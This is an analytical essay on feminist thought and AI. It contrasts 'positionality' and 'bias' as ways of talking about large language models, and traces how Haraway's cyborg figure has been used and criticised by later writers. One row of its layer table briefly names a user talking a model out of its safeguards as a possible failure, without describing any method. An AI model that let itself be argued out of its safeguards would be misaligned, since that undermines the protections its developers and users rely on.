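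Murray-Rust and colleagues go further and want positionality to replace bias as the main way of talking about large language models. They argue that bias is always a deviation from some standard. For a hiring system, the law or a benchmark can supply that standard. But someone who asks a chatbot for a eulogy, or for its thoughts on a strike, has no decision to audit and no correct output to compare with the response. Researchers often leave the standard out even when they could state it. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a review by Sourojit Ghosh and Kyra Wilson, who found that 82 per cent of 189 papers on AI bias gave no working definition of the term.

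They propose asking instead where an answer comes from. They describe a model's position as building up in layers, and at each layer they separate the position of the people who made it, the behaviour those people intended, and the behaviour that resulted. The table gives one choice and one mishap for each layer.

| Layer | Who chooses what | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The world's texts | Authors write for human readers | A model repeats satire as fact |
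| Corpus | Developers pick sites, languages and filters | A filter for harmful text removes a dialect |
| Fine-tuning | Companies write principles and raters compare answers | The model fails to follow the principles |
| System prompt (standing instructions, usually hidden) | The deploying company sets identity and style | The model's earlier character shows through the assigned one |
| Interface | Designers choose the chat window and the word "I" | Confident wording wins trust whatever its accuracy |
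| Conversation | The user sets a purpose or a role | The user talks the model out of its safeguards |

People at some of these stages have to disclose far more about themselves than people at others. Murray-Rust and colleagues observe that statements about the people behind a system mostly concern those with little power over it, such as annotators and users, while vendors offer general professions of neutrality. Arzberger and colleagues did describe their own social position in their paper, but the workers revisited painful memories for £9 an hour, and the executives who approve a model's principles do nothing comparable. Haraway objected that some people get to pass as unmarked, and making reflexivity a duty for annotators alone would reproduce that problem.

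Murray-Rust and colleagues take the idea of layers partly from Haraway, quoting her on how "every layer of the onion" of science and technology can be shown to be contestable. In her essay, the phrase describes the appeal of social constructionism, which she went on to criticise. An analysis of layers has the same weakness, because it can show that people made choices at every stage without showing which choice was a mistake.

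Murray-Rust and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal. The first is that they have taken a concept that marginalised people developed to defend their own knowledge and applied it to corporate products. They reply that they use it to attack the excessive trust people place in those products. The second is that a model isn't an accountable speaker. They agree, and say they are describing how people treat its output as though somebody had spoken. That is reasonable, but it means a model has a position only in a weaker sense than Haraway's. The people who can answer for it are those in the middle column of the table, and there may be thousands of them.

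A harder problem is that a model's position may not be stable. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which the framing of the question explained about 90 per cent of the variation in models' answers to a political quiz. An auditor who reports a model's position may therefore be describing mostly the effect of the prompt. Murray-Rust and colleagues allow for this by treating the conversation as a separate layer, but then the position belongs to a particular exchange and would be of little use to a buyer comparing two models. Their paper brings together other people's findings without testing anything, so it is not yet clear whether auditors who ask about position discover things that auditors who ask about bias would miss.

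### A view from everywhere?

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, is similarly dissatisfied with the word "bias" but reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. The political philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own class, race, sex or talents. Critics reply that nobody can forget such things at will. Neuman points out that a language model has none of these traits, yet its training data describe a vast range of lives. He suggests that it might approach impartiality by accumulating identities, whereas Rawls removed them, and calls the result a "view from everywhere".

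Haraway had already called claiming to be everywhere equally a "god trick", but Neuman's argument is more careful than his slogan. He concedes that rich, literate and English-speaking people produce far more of the text that models learn from, and that many marginalised people appear in it only through outsiders' descriptions. He also lists less flattering reasons a model might sound fair: it may be averaging the opinions in its corpus, repeating the outlook of lawyers, academics and journalists, or using the language its developers rewarded. He wants institutions that answer to the people affected to keep authority over real decisions.

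Neuman proposes experiments with imaginary groups called the Orins, Belans and Taves to tell these explanations apart. A researcher would give each group an income, a state of health and a level of risk, ask a model to choose a policy, and then repeat the question with familiar labels such as "Black" or "rich". A model whose choice changed would be responding to the label. Neuman also suggests comparing models before and after fine-tuning to see which stage introduces the apparent fairness. He promises data in the abstract on how people and models judge moral dilemmas, but the paper contains only designs for these tests.

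Murray-Rust and colleagues answer that this everywhere is "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address", because a particular company sampled, filtered and tuned it. Santy and colleagues' results give them some support, since a view from everywhere should not agree best with young Western graduates. Neuman's hypothesis could still hold in a narrower form. A model might treat Orins and Belans alike while holding to one tradition's idea of what they are owed, just as a judge can be impartial between two parties while applying one country's law. Neuman himself says that consistent talk of rights and inclusion may reflect a cosmopolitan liberalism, and that calling it unbiased would make one historical morality the neutral baseline. His experiments could show that the model was impartial between people, but not that it had no position on values.

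### Where bias is the better word

Bias remains the more useful concept wherever someone makes a decision and there is a standard to judge it by. For example, the law forbids an employer to reject people because of their race, and an auditor can compare rejection rates. The errors that Buolamwini exposed in facial recognition are another case. If the police wrongly identified someone using the software, saying that it has a standpoint would only weaken that person's complaint. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that bias is the more useful concept for decision-making systems. But the same language model can write a eulogy and sort job applications, so whether "bias" or "standpoint" fits depends on how the model is used. Questions of fact also provide a standard, even in an open-ended chat.

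Someone still has to choose the standard because, as Neuman notes, a system cannot always give groups equal error rates, equal accuracy and equally reliable risk scores at once. An auditor who reports bias should therefore say which of these the system failed to provide. Asking about position then helps to show who preferred that measure and who is worse off without the others.

AI fairness researchers had not widely taken up these questions by 2024. That year, Klein and D'Ignazio wrote that feminist work "remains a small minority" at FAccT, the field's main conference. They named ten papers but gave no total, so this was an informed impression rather than a count. Hancox-Li and Kumar had presented their argument there in 2021, and Arzberger and colleagues presented their study of annotators there in 2026.

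## What became of the cyborg in feminist writing about AI?

Haraway's cyborg is more famous than her account of objectivity, but it seems to have had less influence on people who build or test AI systems. Artists, disability scholars and essayists have used it more, and several of them have also criticized it.

### The 1985 manifesto

After Ronald Reagan was elected US president, the journal *Socialist Review* asked several feminists to write about the future of socialist feminism. In *Feminist, Queer, Crip* (2013), the disability scholar Alison Kafer writes that the journal's East Coast editors thought Haraway's reply was antifeminist and naive about technology and wanted to reject it, but the Berkeley editors published it.

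In *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1991), a later version of the essay, Haraway claims that everyone had become a cyborg, part organism and part machine, by the late twentieth century, because three boundaries had broken down. The first was between humans and animals. She thinks neither language nor tool use convincingly separates them any more. The second was between organisms and machines. Biologists had come to describe living things as systems that process coded information, while newer machines made it hard to tell what develops by itself from what somebody designed. The third, which she treats as part of the second, was between the physical and the non-physical. Microelectronic devices are everywhere and almost invisible. Their signals move easily around the world but people do not, and she mentions "immense human pain in Detroit and Singapore".

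One sentence in this passage now sounds like a forecast of AI: "Our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert." The sociologist Nicholas Gane asked Haraway about it in *When We Have Never Been Human, What Is to Be Done?* (2006). She replied that she meant it seriously as a remark about machines, but also as a complaint about the passivity of her political friends.

Haraway calls the cyborg an "ironic political myth", and by irony she means holding on to incompatible things because both are true. The cyborg came out of military research and capitalism, but she thinks it may be unfaithful to these origins, as illegitimate children often are. A cyborg world could mean total control of the planet, or it could mean people living without fear of their kinship with animals and machines. Haraway wants readers to keep both possibilities in view. She therefore rejects "a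 demonology of technology", including the feminist hope of returning to a natural female body, but she doesn't claim that technology will free anyone.

Haraway also used the myth to make a political argument. If nothing in nature unites women, they have to unite by choice, through what she calls affinity. She took much of this from Chela Sandoval, who had described "women of colour" as a group that people formed deliberately, with no essential criterion for membership.

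### The homework economy and data labelling

Haraway calls the new system of power the "informatics of domination". People justified the older system by appealing to supposedly natural hierarchies of race and sex. In the new one, managers and scientists treat everything, including people, as components they can take apart, recombine and exchange once they have a common code. She presents the change in a long table of paired terms, in which "labour" gives way to "robotics" and "mind" to "artificial intelligence", but the essay contains little else about AI.

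Haraway borrowed the term "homework economy" from Richard Gordon, who used it for a restructuring that gave jobs in general the features of jobs once done only by women. Workers in this economy are easy to replace, and their hours extend beyond any fixed working day. The term covers men as well as women, and work in factories and offices as well as at home. Haraway writes that new technologies made this economy possible but did not cause it.

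Much of this description fits the people who label data for AI companies. Meghan O'Gieblyn makes the connection in *Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise* (2026), an essay for The Yale Review. She describes contract workers in poorer countries who earn two dollars an hour, and skilled freelancers in North America who label data from home. One such freelancer, profiled in a newspaper, was a flight attendant on unpaid maternity leave. Subcontractors hire workers around the world who have little contact with one another, which makes organising hard.

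The comparison is limited because a pay rate and a profile of three women do not show who does most of the labelling, or whether the work has replaced steadier jobs. Haraway was describing a change across whole economies, in which men lost unionised work and women's wages had to support more households. Her distinction between what technology makes possible and what it causes is still useful. Software lets a company send labelling tasks anywhere, but the company sets the pay and could raise it without changing the software.

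### What later writers took from the cyborg

In *Agencies in Technology Design*, Suchman credits Haraway with reclaiming the cyborg, which had become an icon of masculine and military projects. On Suchman's reading, Haraway thought the cyborg could represent the benefits of close connections between people and machines, as long as those who study these connections also examine the labour that makes them work. Suchman warns that when this labour is hidden, "humans disappear and artifacts are mystified".

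One of Suchman's examples is Margun Aanestad's study of keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon watches a video monitor instead of looking into a large incision. Staff, most of them women, had to keep rearranging the equipment to make this possible. The nurses' work became more central to the operation while the nurses themselves became less visible. The same approach applies to AI and robotics, which Suchman had studied since the 1980s, because a machine that appears to act alone usually has people setting it up and correcting it. She also draws on ethnographies of work and on the physicist Karen Barad, so the cyborg is only one source of her method.

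Legacy Russell, a curator and writer, draws on Haraway more ambivalently. Her book *Glitch Feminism* (2020) followed two decades of cyberfeminism, a movement of artists and theorists who saw the internet as a means of feminist revolution. In *Cyborgs without organs*, Husain (2021) argues that most cyberfeminists reduced the cyborg to a woman who goes online and dropped Haraway's concern with differences among women. Russell sums up the problem as white women producing white theory and therefore "white cyberspace". She extends the criticism to Haraway's manifesto itself in an excerpt in Spike Art Magazine's *Legacy Russell's Glitch-y Cybersomatics*.

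Russell shares Haraway's view that bodies are made and can be remade, partly through machines. She replaces the cyborg with the glitch, an error she celebrates as "a vehicle of refusal" (quoted in E3W Review of Books). Her examples come from art, such as Zach Blas's "collective masks", which hinder the collection of biometric data. A mask can protect its wearer but doesn't help people whose faces are already in a database. Husain defends the book as preparation for political demands but acknowledges that it makes none about infrastructure.

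A more optimistic use comes from *We Are All Chimeras*, a paper listed in the programme of a Los Angeles conference in April 2026. It concerns qualitative research, where scholars disagree about whether AI should help to analyse material such as interviews. The abstract rejects the assumption that humans and AI are separate, because researchers have always worked through notebooks and tape recorders, and it invites them to take "pleasure in the confusion of boundaries". It omits the rest of Haraway's sentence, which calls for "responsibility in their construction". That half matters more to a researcher deciding whether to give a participant's interview to a chatbot, because a chatbot, unlike a tape recorder, interprets the interview, and somebody has to answer for the mistake if it misreads it.

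The cyborg appears less often in technical work on AI ethics. D'Ignazio and Klein on data, Arzberger and colleagues on annotators, and Murray-Rust and colleagues on language models all work with the idea of situated knowledges, though these few works may not represent the field. A likely reason is that situated knowledges gives researchers something to check, such as who chose the labels in a dataset, and the cyborg offers no comparable procedure.

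### O'Gieblyn on blurred boundaries and perfect communication

O'Gieblyn thinks blurred boundaries now serve companies. Software firms market chatbots to professional women as patient mentors, much as advertisers once sold dishwashers to housewives. Haraway's "joint kinship" with machines sounds like corporate doublespeak to a clerk or paralegal working beside the program that may replace her. O'Gieblyn also argues that the cyborg has lost its power to shock, because people often cannot tell whether a human or a machine wrote something. She proposes the wraith as a better monster for the present, since a pornographic deepfake gives a woman's face and voice a second life against her will.

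Feminists have mostly responded to deepfakes by asking for laws. O'Gieblyn thinks that trying to redraw the line between real and fake conflicts with Haraway's enthusiasm for new technology. The conflict seems smaller than O'Gieblyn suggests, because Haraway wanted people to take responsibility for boundaries as well as enjoy crossing them, and passing a law that makes someone answer for a deepfake is a way of taking that responsibility.

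Her complaint that Haraway offered few concrete suggestions is largely fair, though the manifesto does contain some. Haraway says organising women in paid work should be a high priority and names District 925, a union for American office workers. She also hopes for alliances with the many Silicon Valley engineers who did not want to do military research. But she does not explain how either group would gain control over the technology.

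O'Gieblyn finds the manifesto most relevant to AI where Haraway describes cyborg politics as a struggle against "perfect communication", meaning a single code "that translates all meaning perfectly". Haraway was thinking of fields such as cybernetics and genetics, in which a common code made everything easier to control. O'Gieblyn applies the idea to large language models. She says that companies design these models to make communication as efficient as possible, and that the models steer people towards familiar solutions and ready-made phrases. The extension is reasonable, because if millions of people draft their letters with a few models, the preferences of a few companies will affect a great deal of writing.

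O'Gieblyn's remedy is harder to accept. Like Haraway, who recommended noise and pollution, she thinks resistance requires "cultivating chaos". But she has just described a world in which fakes circulate freely and detection software seems about as reliable as chance. More noise could make it even harder for a woman to prove that a video of her is fake.

O'Gieblyn also contends that machine learning is the opposite of new storytelling because it recasts material from the past. But Haraway's own examples of cyborg writing are "retold stories". Chicana writers such as Cherríe Moraga retold the story of Malinche, the Indigenous interpreter and mistress of the conquistador Cortés, turning her from the evil mother of tradition into a figure of survival. These writers also used old material, so using it cannot in itself be a fault in a model's output. A better objection would be that a company's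 model tends to repeat the traditional version unless someone asks for another.

### Disabled people as model cyborgs

Kafer objects to how Haraway uses disabled people in the manifesto. Haraway writes that "paraplegics and other severely handicapped people" perhaps have the most intense experiences of merging with machines. Her one example is a fictional character, a girl in an Anne McCaffrey novel whose brain is installed in a spaceship. Kafer complains that Haraway presents disabled people as obvious cyborgs without discussing what they think of their equipment or whether they can get it.

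She supplies some of the missing facts. A "cyborg-style" artificial hand cost $18,000, while almost a third of disabled people in the United States lived below the poverty line. A leg brace can make walking easier and also damage the skin. The anthropologist Steven Kurzman accepts the word "cyborg" only because of how his artificial leg was paid for and made. It cost $11,000, his insurer paid, and he had to take a job to get the insurance. Its materials came from the same military technology that had blown the legs off other young men.

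Reeve (2012), in *Cyborgs, cripples and icrip*, observes that disabled cyborgs are largely absent from work based on Haraway. This is compatible with Kafer's complaint, despite appearing to contradict it, because writers can use disabled people as illustrations while leaving out their experience.

Kafer nevertheless wants to keep the cyborg as a figure. Haraway's idea of affinity suits a movement in which people with different experiences, such as a blind person and an amputee, may want the same law. Kafer proposes calling people cyborgs because of their politics rather than the devices they use. By that definition, Laura Hershey, who used a power wheelchair and a ventilator, would be a cyborg because she campaigned against the telethon of a muscular dystrophy charity after having been its poster child. In *Crip Technoscience Manifesto*, Hamraie and Fritsch take from Haraway the idea that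 technology is never innocent. They acknowledge that many devices disabled people use have military and colonial origins, but still think technology can serve disability justice.

Haraway's defenders can reply that the cyborg was a political fiction, not a programme. In a later chapter, *Manifesting Manifestos*, Kafer cites the literary critic Janet Lyon, who says that Haraway wanted a complicated ironic myth and not a "specific agenda". Haraway told Gane that she had not been expressing "blissed-out techno-bunny joy", and that people needed to understand the world of information systems if they wanted to be more than its victims. This is a good answer to the charge that she left no instructions but a poor one to Kafer, because a fiction that uses real people as symbols can still misdescribe them. Haraway later conceded as much about Asian women who assemble computer chips, whom the manifesto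 also presents as cyborgs. She agreed that this ended up "further imperializing" the Malaysian factory worker.

### What Haraway has said about AI

In a 2019 interview for Logic, *A Giant Bumptious Litter*, Haraway herself called cyborgs "rather klutzy, a bit like R2-D2 or a pacemaker", and wondered whether they still captured how people live with digital technology. She wanted to keep them as one figure among many. She also said that a new map of the economy would have to include migration, natural resource extraction, and surveillance with no single centre.

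In January 2026 the journalist Laura Flanders asked Haraway what a new manifesto would contain. Haraway answered, in Laura Flanders & Friends' *Donna Haraway on Cyborgs, "Oddkin" & Resisting the Monoculture of the Mind*, that it would have to deal with the world of OpenAI, which did not exist in 1985. She would also write about "monocultures of the mind", meaning the flattening of thought into purely instrumental thinking. Her example was the Trump administration's replacement of professional officials with functionaries, and she drew on Hannah Arendt's account of how skill turned into obedience under the Nazis. Readers who take the phrase as a diagnosis of language models are adding their own interpretation.

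When Flanders mentioned algorithms, Haraway said that data mining and algorithms shape people's surroundings and "give us this world rather than the world we need", but she did not say who is responsible for either. Earlier in the conversation she had raised data centres unprompted, describing their demand for energy and the land left sterile where they are built. In the manifesto she had written that the best machines were "made of sunshine", because they were nothing but signals, and had described the harm to workers' lives. In 2026 she added the harm to the land, while repeating that she had never sympathised with an anti-technology point of view.
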